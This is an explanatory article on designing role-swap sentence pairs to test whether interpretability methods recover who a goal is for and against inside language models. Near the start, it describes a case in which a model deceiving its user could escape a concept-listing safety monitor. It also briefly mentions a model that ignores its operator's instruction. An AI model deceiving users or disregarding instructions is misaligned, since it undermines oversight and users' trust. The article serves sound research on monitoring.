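# Role-swap minimal pairs: testing whether interpretability methods recover who a goal is for and against

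## Why a set of concepts does not determine a goal

The instructions "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana" use the same four words but state opposite goals. They form a role-swap pair, meaning two sentences that have the same relation and participants but with two of the participants swapped. Such pairs can test methods from interpretability, the study of what a neural network is doing based on its internal numbers. A researcher gives a language model both sentences, applies a method to the model's internals, and checks whether the results distinguish the sentences and identify who needs protection from whom.

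The terms role, filler and binding come from linguistics and cognitive science. A relation such as protecting has roles: the protector, the protected, and the threat. The person or thing that occupies a role is its filler. In "Protect Ana from Ben", Ana fills the protected role and Ben fills the threat role. The protector is unnamed because it is whoever receives the instruction. Binding is a model's internal representation of which filler occupies which role. "Protect Ben from Ana" has the same roles and fillers but a different binding.

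Reading a model's goals requires the binding between concepts and roles, which determines whom a goal serves and whom it works against. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example relevant to safety monitoring. A model may be planning to deceive its user, or it may have noticed that the user is planning to deceive it. Both cases involve the concepts model, user, plan and deceive, so a monitor that lists active concepts produces the same list for both and can't separate them at any alarm threshold. If that list triggers an alarm, the alarm also goes off when the model has only noticed the user's deception. If it doesn't, the monitor misses the model's own deception.

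A list of concepts is enough to specify some goals. "Introduce Ana to Ben" and "Introduce Ben to Ana", for example, are nearly the same goal. A list is not enough when the goal involves a relation that treats its participants differently, such as protecting, deceiving, obeying or replacing. Dawlah and colleagues argue that most propositions that matter for safety are relational in this way.

### What there is to read inside a model

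A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates in a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. The running total at a token is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Earlier layers also use the stream to pass information to later ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

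Most language models work from left to right, so the vector at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "Protect Ana from Ben", the vector at "Ana" therefore cannot contain the fact that Ben is the threat. The vector at "Ben" could contain both facts, that Ana is to be protected and that Ben is the threat, and so could the vector at a full stop after it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make this argument for using the vector at the full stop to represent a whole sentence in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In the seven language models they studied, such a vector has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

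Researchers usually interpret those numbers by assuming that concepts are directions in activation space. On this view, each concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. This is one version of the Linear Representation Hypothesis, and McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Experiments support this assumption. For instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one network, and when they amplified it, the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

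### Adding concept vectors loses the roles

Let the vectors for Ana, Ben and protecting be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vectors for "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana" both sum to (1, 1, 1), because the order of addition doesn't change the result. The two sums would also be equal with longer vectors or other numbers. Zhang and McCoy (2026) make the same point in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* with a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. The network needs more information than which digits are present, because 2, 7, 1 contains the same digits.

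If two role-swapped sentences produce the same activation, the activation contains no information about who plays which role. A reader, meaning any procedure that takes an activation and returns an answer, will therefore return the same answer to "who needs protection?" for both sentences. That answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the reader scores exactly one half over many such pairs. A reader that guesses randomly, returning "Ana" with probability q, scores q on one sentence and 1 − q on the other, which also averages to one half. The same limit applies to linear readers, nonlinear readers, and large language models trained to describe activations, so replacing a failed method with a more powerful reader would not help.

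The argument has two gaps. The first appears if the model adds its concept vectors with unequal weights. Suppose it gave the protected person a weight of 1 and the threat a weight of 0.5. The sentences would then produce (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. But the weights would then encode role, and they usually encode something else. McCoy and colleagues mention that such weights might express, for example, the model's confidence that a concept is present. If the same number encoded both role and confidence, a weight of 0.5 could mean either a threat or a person detected with low confidence.

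The argument's other gap is that it covers only a single vector. Someone who can read the vectors at every token, in order, can see that "Ana" came before "Ben". A method that pools the concepts from all tokens into one list discards that order, so its output is a bag of concepts whether or not the model's own representation is one.

Conversely, a model's output depends only on its activations, so a model that correctly answers "who needs protection?" for both sentences must have different activations for them somewhere. McCoy and colleagues use this argument to rule out a pure bag of concepts in networks whose behaviour depends on order. A bag of concepts is therefore a serious hypothesis about a particular vector or readout, but a poor one about a whole model that gets roles right.

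### The tensor product code

One vector can hold a binding if the roles have vectors too. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, worked out how in the late 1980s: multiply each filler's vector by the vector of the role it occupies, then add up the products. The multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗. For a vector of n numbers and a vector of m numbers it gives the n × m table of all products of one number from each. A structure with fillers f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, … then has the code

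f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose the fillers are Ana = (1, 0) and Ben = (0, 1), and the roles are protected = (1, 0) and threat = (0, 1). Ana ⊗ protected is then a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and Ben ⊗ threat has its 1 in the bottom right. Their sum, the code for "Protect Ana from Ben", is the identity matrix. The code for "Protect Ben from Ana" has its 1s in the other two corners, so it is the identity matrix with its columns swapped.

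| | "Protect Ana from Ben": protected | "Protect Ana from Ben": threat | "Protect Ben from Ana": protected | "Protect Ben from Ana": threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Written as plain lists, the codes are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The last step is still addition, but multiplying first ties each name to a role. The verb could also have a role vector and a product, but the example leaves them out because that product would be the same in both sentences.

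Multiplying the matrix by a role's vector gives the vector of whoever fills that role, an operation called unbinding. The identity matrix times (1, 0) is (1, 0), which is Ana, so Ana is protected. The exchanged matrix times (1, 0) is (0, 1), which is Ben, so Ben is protected. Multiplying either matrix by (0, 1) gives the threat.

The example is easy because its two role vectors are at right angles. If threat is instead (1, 1), the roles overlap. "Protect Ana from Ben" now has the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the protected vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), a blend of Ana and Ben. Recovering Ana alone requires a vector whose dot product with "protected" is 1 and with "threat" is 0. Here that vector is (1, −1), and multiplying the matrix by it gives (1, 0), which is Ana. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none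 is a weighted sum of the others.

Subtracting one sentence's code from the other's shows how much there is for a reader to find:

(Ana − Ben) ⊗ (protected − threat)

The difference is the gap between the fillers multiplied by the gap between the roles. If the two roles had the same vector, the difference would be zero and the tensor product code would reduce to a bag of concepts. McCoy and colleagues use this case, with one role for everything, as their null hypothesis. If the role vectors are distinct but nearly parallel, the difference is small and noise can hide it. Because a model can encode a binding more or less strongly, a reader's score somewhat above one half may be due to a weak encoding or a bad reader.

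McCoy and colleagues test a version that unrolls the matrix into a vector, then stretches, rotates and shifts it. This preserves the geometry but makes the individual numbers unreadable to a person, so nobody expects to find an identity matrix inside a language model. They have fitted codes of this kind to the activations of real language models with considerable success, as have Zhang and McCoy. None of these researchers argues that a network literally computes tensor products, and a good fit would not show that it does, because several rival schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of the transformed code.

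### One concept for every combination

Plain addition can still separate the sentences if the model has a concept for each filler in each role. "Protect Ana from Ben" becomes the sum of Ana-as-protected and Ben-as-threat, and its reversal becomes the sum of Ben-as-protected and Ana-as-threat, which is a different sum of different vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this proposal in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, during the 1980s debates over whether neural networks could represent structured thoughts, and thought it hopeless.

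Their complaint was partly about the number of vectors. With F fillers and R roles, the model needs F × R separate concept vectors, whereas the tensor product code needs F + R. Both counts are four for two people in two roles, but they are 160 and 82 for 80 occupations in two roles, and 200,000 and 10,020 for 10,000 nouns in 20 roles. Zhang and McCoy judge that the number for a natural language "seems hopelessly large". The count alone may not be decisive, given how much large models memorise. A more serious problem is that nothing carries over between combinations. Ana-as-protected and Ana-as-threat are unrelated vectors with similar labels, so whatever a model learns about Ana in one role it has to learn again for the other.

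The problem gets worse when a belief contains two relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. As a set of features, it is John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient, where the agent is the one who acts and the patient is the one acted on. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features. Distinguishing the two beliefs requires more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". With 100 people and 50 relations, one feature for each ordered pair of different people in each relation makes 495,000 features, and longer sentences multiply that number. Fodor and Pylyshyn put the eventual total at about the number of sentences in the language.

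A tensor product code with only two roles, agent and patient, fails on the same example because it also records that John and Bill are agents but not what each is the agent of. But it is easier to fix. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) allows products of three or more vectors, so the product can include a vector for the clause each role belongs to. However, each extra vector multiplies the length of the code.

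The Ana and Ben example cannot show which of the two accounts is true of a model. Each of its vectors contains a single 1, so every cell of the matrix stands for one combination, and the top left cell stands for Ana-as-protected. Smolensky treats this one-unit-per-combination scheme as a special case of the tensor product. The accounts differ over combinations that an analyst has not yet seen. If roles and fillers have their own vectors, an analyst who has seen Ana protected and other people as threats can work out the encoding of Ana as a threat. If every combination is its own concept, the analyst has no basis for a prediction. McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this sort, and it favoured separate roles and fillers in nearly all the networks they tried. Under either account the encoding contains the binding, so a method's failure on a role-swap test cannot be attributed to the encoding.

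### Encoding, reporting and pursuing

A result on a role-swap pair might support any of three claims. The weakest is that the model encodes the binding between names and roles, meaning that its activations depend on whether Ana is the one protected or the threat, and not only on which name came first. A separate claim is that an interpretability method recovers the binding, so that its output changes in the right direction when Ana and Ben swap roles and stays the same when only the wording changes. The third, which matters most for safety, is that the model pursues the goal and acts to keep Ana safe from Ben.

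A model can encode a binding that a method fails to report. Adding together the columns of either matrix in the table gives (1, 1), so a method that sums over roles recovers only which concepts are present, even though the matrix also encodes their roles. Dawlah and colleagues found something similar in practice with a lens, a tool that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Role was easy to recover from the residual stream but mostly missing from the part that the lens reads.

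A method can also give the right answer without reading any binding. Given only the concepts protect, child and wolf, a method with some world knowledge will infer that the child needs protection, and it will usually be right. Even when a method does recover a binding from an activation, that binding may not affect what the model does next. Dawlah and colleagues therefore distinguish the representation a model uses to assign roles from what it outputs about those roles when asked, and they edit activations as well as read them.

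A model can encode the binding without pursuing the goal. A model that reads a novel in which a villain orders "Protect Ben from Ana" has to encode the binding to follow the plot, and so does a model that translates the sentence into French, but neither acquires a goal concerning Ben by doing so. A model can also encode its operator's instruction perfectly and ignore it. Dawlah and colleagues use sentences about doctors and nurses, teachers and students, and drivers and passengers, and the model only has to answer questions about them, so their results are evidence about encoding and reporting, not pursuit. Testing for pursuit requires a situation in which the two role-swapped goals call for different actions, such as one where Ben asks the model for Ana's address.

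## Writing the sentence pairs

A reader can often get a role-swap pair right without using the binding. In "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana", the person to protect comes first both times, so a reader that returns the first name scores 100%. Writing good test pairs mostly means finding and blocking shortcuts like this one. Before that, the tester has to decide which kind of change in a goal to test.

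### Three ways to change a goal

| Change | From | To | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Protect Ana from Ben | Protect Ben from Ana | none |
| Reversal of attitude | Help Ana | Hinder Ana | the verb |
| Both | Help Ana | Hinder Ben | the verb and the name |

Only the role swap uses the same words in both sentences. Reversing the attitude replaces "help" with "hinder", so a method can pass by listing the active concepts, without recovering any binding. Pairs that differ in a preposition, such as "Steal for Ana" and "Steal from Ana", have the same weakness.

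Language models can also register changes of wording much more easily than role swaps. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested this in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, using versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all small models from 2018 and 2019. They measured how much a verb's probability fell when it didn't fit its context. In some items they swapped the participants, so that "which customer the waitress served" became "which waitress the customer served". In others they replaced a participant ("which readers the author had hired") or changed the verb's ending ("the meal was devouring"). The probability fell less for the swaps than for either change of wording, and in the smallest GPT-2 it didn't fall for the swaps at all. Probes for picking out the misfit verbs were nearly perfect when the ending changed, presumably because the ending revealed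 the answer.

A reversal of attitude has a simple definition in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define the reward of an agent who helps or hinders another as

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of one's own action)

The weight ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size is how much the agent cares about the other agent relative to its own costs. This definition covers very different behaviour. In the maze animations that Ullman and colleagues showed to 20 adults, helping could mean pushing another figure towards a flower, moving a boulder out of its way or stepping aside. When a model used the definition to infer goals, its inferences correlated with the viewers' judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

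The same definition shows when "help Ana" and "hinder Ben" amount to one goal. Let a and b be the payoffs to Ana and Ben, and suppose that all the available actions cost the same. Ana's helper ranks outcomes by a, and Ben's hinderer ranks them by −b. If the payoffs always sum to a constant k, then −b = a − k, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking. When Ana and Ben divide ten coins, for example, Ana's helper prefers a split of 7 and 3 to a split of 4 and 6, and so does Ben's hinderer. The two goals can come apart when the sum varies:

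| Outcome | Payoff to Ana | Payoff to Ben | Value to Ana's helper | Value to Ben's hinderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | **5** | −5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 4 | **−1** |

Someone helping Ana picks the first outcome, while someone hindering Ben picks the second, in which Ana loses one point and Ben loses four. A test that contrasts "help Ana" with "hinder Ben" needs a situation like this one, where the two goals lead to different choices. If Ana and Ben were playing chess against each other, helping Ana would also hinder Ben, so a method that reported the same goal for both instructions would arguably be right.

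Weights on utility don't capture everything in a role swap. "Protect Ana from Ben" puts a positive weight on Ana's utility, but it need not put any weight on Ben's, since someone who protects Ana may wish Ben well. "Protect Ana from Cleo" puts the same weight on Ana's utility but requires watching a different person. If a sentence has only two names, a method that identifies the protected person can find the threat by elimination. Testing the threat role separately therefore requires a bystander, as in "Protect Ana from Ben while Cleo waits".

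### Participants who could fill either role

If a method always answers that the child is to be protected from the wolf, adding "Protect the wolf from the child" lowers its score to one half. But the reversed sentence is also odd, and a probe that detects oddness can use that as a cue. By answering "protect the child" when the sentence is normal and "protect the wolf" when it is odd, it would get both right without identifying who fills which role. Many obvious reversals have this problem. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which used reversals as a comparison in a study of ambiguous words, lists a cat chasing a mouse, a lion hunting a zebra and a doctor examining a patient, each paired with its unlikely reversal.

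The model may also misread an odd sentence, which would make a good method look bad. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) measured this with sentences like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", nesting up to six clauses to make them harder. Half of the sentences were plausible and half were not (a mailman seats a waiter, for instance). Three models from 2025, answering without extended reasoning, did about equally well on both halves with one or two nested clauses. With six, they averaged over nine percentage points worse on the implausible half. Short instructions are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but a long scenario with a complicated plot may not be.

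Occupations bring in more world knowledge than they seem to. In an example from Dawlah and colleagues, a model reads a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer, then completes an answer to "Who treated someone?". The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more likely "doctor" is than "lawyer". When the doctor did the treating, the log-odds were +8.75 for the active sentence and +8.37 for the passive one. When the lawyer did, they were −2.38 and −1.00.

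All four numbers have the right sign, but they average about +3.4 instead of zero, so the model leans towards "doctor" whatever the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the model being more confident in naming the agent than in declining to name the patient. A simpler explanation is that doctors treat people and lawyers don't. Repeating the example with a neutral verb such as "thanked" would help show which explanation is right.

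Personal names avoid most of this. With Ana and Ben, a reader might still guess that the woman needs protection from the man. Two names of the same gender would remove that hint.

Research on vision-language models, which take both images and text, shows that a method can do well on a test by judging plausibility while ignoring what the test is meant to measure. Many benchmarks in that field present an image with a true caption and a false one, often made by swapping or replacing words, and count how often a model prefers the true caption. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran two text-only models on ten such tasks. These models had no access to the images and picked the more sensible or more grammatical caption. On nine of the ten tasks, they beat the best versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The false captions included implausible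 ones, such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a model can reject without seeing the image.

Hsieh and colleagues then built a benchmark to avoid this flaw. They had ChatGPT write sensible false captions, removed by hand any that were true of the image, and discarded pairs until neither the true nor the false captions tended to be more plausible or grammatical. The accuracy of their two text-only models fell to about 50%. But Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that other text-only models still scored well above that. One trained only on captions averaged 79%, against 73% for CLIP, and scored 75% to 77% on the captions with swapped words. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to people having written the true captions and a language model the false ones. Filtering with one model leaves differences that another model can detect.

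Role-swap pairs can avoid this if both sentences come from one template and each name appears once in each slot, because then neither sentence is an edited version of the other. It still seems worth comparing the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two sentences, as a text-only check, and dropping any names for which one sentence is clearly more likely.

### Separating role from word order

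Each role has to come first in half of the sentences so that word order doesn't predict the answer. The passive and the cleft are two convenient ways to do this in English. A cleft splits a clause in two to stress one part of it, as in "It was Ana who paid Ben."

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests whether models can still tell who did what to whom when the word order changes. Each of its 192 images shows one person in red and one in blue, one doing something to the other, such as pushing or feeding. The person acting wears red as often as blue and can be on either side. A model judges whether a sentence describes the scene correctly. MiniCPM-V-4.5 did well on many sentences that named the agent first, but on sentences that named the patient first, it got 6.8% right in German and 6.0% in Turkish. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably treating whoever was named first as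 the agent. A test with only agent-first sentences would have missed this. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in both orders.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, use the passive in the same way to study what is inside language models. For their first experiment they wrote 94 sentences in which either participant could plausibly do the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four versions of each:

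| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Swapped roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The most useful comparison is between two variants of "The lawyer saved the author", the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" and the role-swapped "The author saved the lawyer". Both variants put the author first and use the same verb, but only the passive keeps the original roles. If a model's activations mainly reflected who did what to whom, the passive would be closer to the original than the role-swapped sentence is. In all four models that Denning and colleagues tested, the passive was further from the original than the role-swapped sentence was.

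Their second experiment tested whether a trained classifier could find the roles anywhere in a model's activations. The first set of sentences was too easy for this test because it contained only actives and passives, so the agent came first unless the sentence contained "by". If the activations encoded both the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", a classifier could combine the two to compute the roles, even if the model had not. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 new sentences about one person giving something to another, using twelve structures, each with the roles both ways round, and 50 sets of participants and objects.

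The twelve structures weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. Sorting them by whether they contain "by" and by which person comes first gives three groups:

| Number of structures | Contains "by" | Person named first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | giver | The man gave the milk to the woman. |
| 5 | yes | recipient | The woman was given the milk by the man. |
| 1 | no | recipient | It was the woman who the man gave the milk to. |

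The rule "the giver comes first unless there is a 'by'" still holds for eleven of the twelve sentence structures. The classifier had to judge whether two sentences with different structures assign the roles the same way. The rule gets this wrong only when one of the two has the exceptional structure, which is true of 11 of the 66 possible pairings. A classifier that used the rule would therefore score 83%, so a result of around 80% is weaker evidence than it looks.

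A better set would balance the orders among sentences without "by". For example, Ana is the payer in both "It was Ana who paid Ben" and "It was Ben who Ana paid". Dawlah and colleagues do something like this with families of four sentences that cross one participant's role with its position. They build these families in four kinds of construction.

### Paraphrase controls

Almost any edit to a sentence changes a model's activations, so a method that reacts to every edit would get a perfect score on a test made up only of role swaps. Paraphrase controls help detect such methods. They change the wording or word order but keep everyone's role the same, so the method's answer should not change.

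Vision-language research again provides a warning. To make CLIP more sensitive to meaning, several groups trained it to reject hard negatives, which are false captions that differ only slightly from true ones, and benchmark scores rose. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) then added hard positives, which differ just as slightly but are still true. For the caption "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door" and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

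One of the retrained models, DAC-LLM, scored the original caption above a hard negative with a replaced word 87.6% of the time. It scored both the original and the hard positive, a true rewording, above the hard negative only 48.9% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. Its average scores were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives. Kamath and colleagues attribute the low scores for hard positives to the training data, in which every small edit had made a caption false, so the model could do well just by detecting edits.

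The opposite shortcut is never to react to an edit. Kamath and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on hard positives alone, and it did poorly because it had learned to ignore edits. In *ROLECUE*, the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted almost every sentence, so it was right about nearly all the correct ones and wrong about nearly all the others. A method that never reacts passes every paraphrase control, so these controls are informative only alongside role swaps.

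It also helps to have more than one kind of control. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model only on swapped phrases, it didn't learn to handle replaced words, and training on replaced words didn't help with swaps. Similarly, a method that is unaffected by a change of word order may still be affected by a synonym. In the set by Denning and colleagues, the passive tests the effect of word order, and "The attorney rescued the writer" tests the effect of synonyms.

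A language model can write the paraphrases, given strict instructions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) includes prompts for changing only the voice of a sentence or turning it into a cleft, with instructions to flag any sentence for which this doesn't work. The prompt for changing voice also requires keeping the agent in a "by" phrase, because a passive like "The author was saved" is grammatical but omits one of the two roles. Someone should still read the results, since a paraphrase that accidentally swaps the roles would cause a correct answer to be scored as an error.

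### Names of equal length

If "Ana" is one token and the other name is three, the word "from" comes two tokens later in one sentence of the role-swap pair than in the other. A probe that reads the vector at "from" can then use the word's position to identify which name came first. Names of unequal length also cause problems for activation patching, which copies an activation from one sentence into the matching position in another, because the same word can be at different positions in the two sentences.

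Length was a powerful cue in the caption benchmarks. Some of the false captions in *SugarCrepe* add an object or a property to the true one, which makes them longer, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability. Udandarao and colleagues found that total probability under the language model Llama 2 was enough to identify the true caption over 90% of the time in these cases.

The simplest remedy is to use names that are a single token each. Models split text differently, so this needs checking for every model in the test, as Dawlah and colleagues did for the occupation words they used. Many models also treat a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space, so it is safer not to begin any sentence with a name. Active and passive sentences will still differ in length, but this does no harm as long as each form appears equally often with each assignment of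 roles.

### New names and new sentence forms for testing

Some methods, such as probes, have to be fitted to examples before they can be tested. If the same names appear in both the fitting and test sets, a probe can learn what "Ana" looks like near the start of a sentence without learning anything about protection. If the same templates appear in both, it can learn where the protected person goes in each template. The test set therefore needs participants and sentence forms that the fitting set doesn't have.

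Denning and colleagues trained each classifier on ten of their twelve sentence structures, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 choices of two. The same participants appeared in training and testing, however, so a good score would show that a classifier works on new structures but would not show that it works on new participants. Dawlah and colleagues held out both participants and templates when they fitted the role directions they used to edit activations. However, their main set has only three pairs of occupations, and its 2,400 sentences do not make up for that lack of variety.

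Sentences about the same participants should also go in the same set, either fitting or test. If a sentence is in the fitting set and its paraphrase is in the test set, a probe can succeed by matching near copies. If the two halves of a role-swap pair are split between the sets, the same matching gives the wrong answer and can push the score below one half. Lee and colleagues kept the halves of each pair together so that their probes could not match one to the other.

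### A complete family

A family is a set of sentences about the same participants that combines each assignment of roles with each word order. Here is one for Ana and Ben, written as instructions to a model.

| Form | Named first | Ana protected, Ben the threat | Ben protected, Ana the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | protected person | You must protect Ana from Ben. | You must protect Ben from Ana. |
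| Fronted | threat | From Ben you must protect Ana. | From Ana you must protect Ben. |
| Cleft | protected person | It is Ana that you must protect from Ben. | It is Ben that you must protect from Ana. |
| Cleft | threat | It is Ben that you must protect Ana from. | It is Ana that you must protect Ben from. |
| Reworded, passive | protected person | You must not let Ana be hurt by Ben. | You must not let Ben be hurt by Ana. |
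| Reworded, active | threat | You must not let Ben hurt Ana. | You must not let Ana hurt Ben. |

Each row is a role-swap pair, and the sentences within a column are paraphrase controls for one another. No sentence starts with a name. The paraphrases keep Ana on the same side of the relation but are not exact, since protecting her could also mean stopping Ben from robbing her. The same template can be used to write sentence families about Ana and Mia or about Ben and Tom, where gender gives no hint.

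A bag of concepts scores one half on this family, as on any role-swap pair. A reader that always returns the first name also scores one half, because the protected person comes first in three of the six forms. The two clefts are a particularly strict comparison because "It is Ana that you must protect from Ben" and "It is Ben that you must protect Ana from" contain the same nine words and give the same instruction.

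A probe fitted to the "protect" sentences could still get every one right by learning a shortcut, which is that the second name is the threat if it comes straight after "from" and the person to protect otherwise. On the reworded sentences, this rule works for the active form but fails for the passive, so it gets half of them right. The fitting set should therefore take the "protect" sentences from some families, and the test set should include the reworded sentences from others.

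## Checking the model and setting the pass mark

If a method reports the same goal for "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana", the method may have missed the roles, or the model may never have distinguished them. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model who should be protected from whom before examining its internals.

### Asking the model

The doctor and lawyer example from Dawlah and colleagues shows how to check the model. They follow each sentence with the question "Who treated someone?" and the first word of an answer, "The", then record the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" as the next word.

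| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 0.99376 | 0.00016 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 0.99543 | 0.00023 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | 0.26712 | 0.72611 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | 0.08452 | 0.90863 | −2.38 |

In the third row, 0.26712 / 0.72611 is about 0.368, and its natural logarithm is −1.00. The model gets all four sentences right, and the two probabilities add up to more than 0.99 in every row. If both were tiny, the log-odds would compare two words the model was very unlikely to produce.

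The effect of the roles is the difference between two averages, each taken over the two word orders. The average log-odds of "doctor" are (8.75 + 8.37) / 2 = 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and (−1.00 − 2.38) / 2 = −1.69 when the doctor is the patient. The difference is 10.25, so the odds of "doctor" are about 28,000 times higher when the doctor did the treating. Averaging cancels any bias towards the noun that comes first, and subtracting cancels the model's general bias towards "doctor". Word order has a much smaller effect, with log-odds only 0.88 higher on average when the doctor comes first.

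A model can have a large gap and still give wrong answers. If all four log-odds were 3 higher, the gap would still be 10.25, but the model would answer "doctor" every time. It would get half of the sentences wrong even though its probabilities depended heavily on the roles. A tester should therefore record both the gap and the number of right answers.

One family is only an illustration. On their main set, Dawlah and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B-IT answered 99.0% of the role questions correctly, Gemma-3-12B 88.3% and Qwen3.6-27B 79.0%. A method that perfectly reported Qwen's answers would therefore be marked wrong about a fifth of the time.

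A model can also fail one question and pass another about the same roles. Abtahi and Maksud gave Qwen3-VL-8B passive English sentences without images and asked who performed the action. It got 4 of 24 right, which suggests it usually named whoever came first. But it did much better when it had to judge whether such sentences matched an image. A second wording is therefore worth trying before concluding that a model misses the roles. If the question offers lettered options, each item should appear twice, with the letters swapped the second time, as in Abtahi and Maksud's test, so that a preference for "A" cancels out.

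A right answer shows that the model distinguished the roles by the time it answered, but not where it did so. The question comes after the sentence, so the model might work out the agent only when it reaches the question. A method that reads the vector at the sentence's full stop could then correctly find no roles there.

### When models miss a reversal

Some older models missed role reversals. Lee and colleagues point out that the smallest GPT-2's insensitivity to these reversals resembles an early stage of human reading, since they don't produce the N400, a brain response that usually follows an unexpected word.

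Those results mostly no longer hold for large models, but they still hold for small ones. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models on sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and then asked questions such as "Who did the student like?" GPT-5 got 98% right. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 25% without extended reasoning, and a 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma model got 20%. People got 32%, though they saw the words one at a time and had five seconds to answer. Interpretability researchers often use small models because they take less compute to study, and the check is most important for these models.

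Models have more trouble with implausible sentences. On the nested sentences that Madhusudan and colleagues wrote, three models from 2025 answered questions like "Who startled the dog?" correctly 74.6% of the time when the sentence was plausible and 59.5% when it wasn't. Extended reasoning helped a lot. With six nested clauses, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions from 80.9% to 94.6% for plausible sentences and from 43.0% to 91.9% for implausible ones. But a model that reasons first can write the roles down and read them back, so its success is weak evidence of what it encoded while reading the sentence. The check should run the model in the same mode, with or without reasoning, that will be used to collect activations for the method.

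If a method will read activations from a long prompt with several tasks in it, checking the model on isolated sentences is too easy a test, because the rest of the prompt can affect how the model reads a sentence. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, interleaved sums with the words of sentences ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the =") and had models do the arithmetic as well as answer a question about the sentence. GPT-4o then often misread implausible passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", though it had coped with such sentences on their own. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also did slightly worse, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. All three models made more of these errors when the right answer was "no", so yes/no questions need equal numbers of both answers.

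### Keeping only what the model gets right

Researchers often drop the items that a model fails. Emura and Sugawara excluded sentence types that a model got right less than 80% of the time on their own. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) excluded two sentences because the model's predictions didn't depend on the subject as the experiment required. Its appendix lists every sentence with the relevant probabilities and marks the two exclusions, so readers can judge their effect.

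Filtering is reasonable when the aim is to test a method on distinctions the model makes, but it can unbalance a balanced set. Suppose a model leans towards answering "doctor". Given 100 families of four sentences, it correctly answers all 200 sentences in which the doctor is the agent, but only 100 of the 200 in which the doctor is the patient. Keeping only the sentences it got right leaves 300, and the doctor is the agent in two thirds of them, so a reader that always returns "doctor" now scores 67%. Keeping or dropping each family as a whole preserves the balance.

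A model that guessed every answer would still get about 38 of 600 families entirely right, and these would look like families whose roles it could identify. Asking the questions again in different words would cut the number to about two, provided the second set of guesses was independent of the first.

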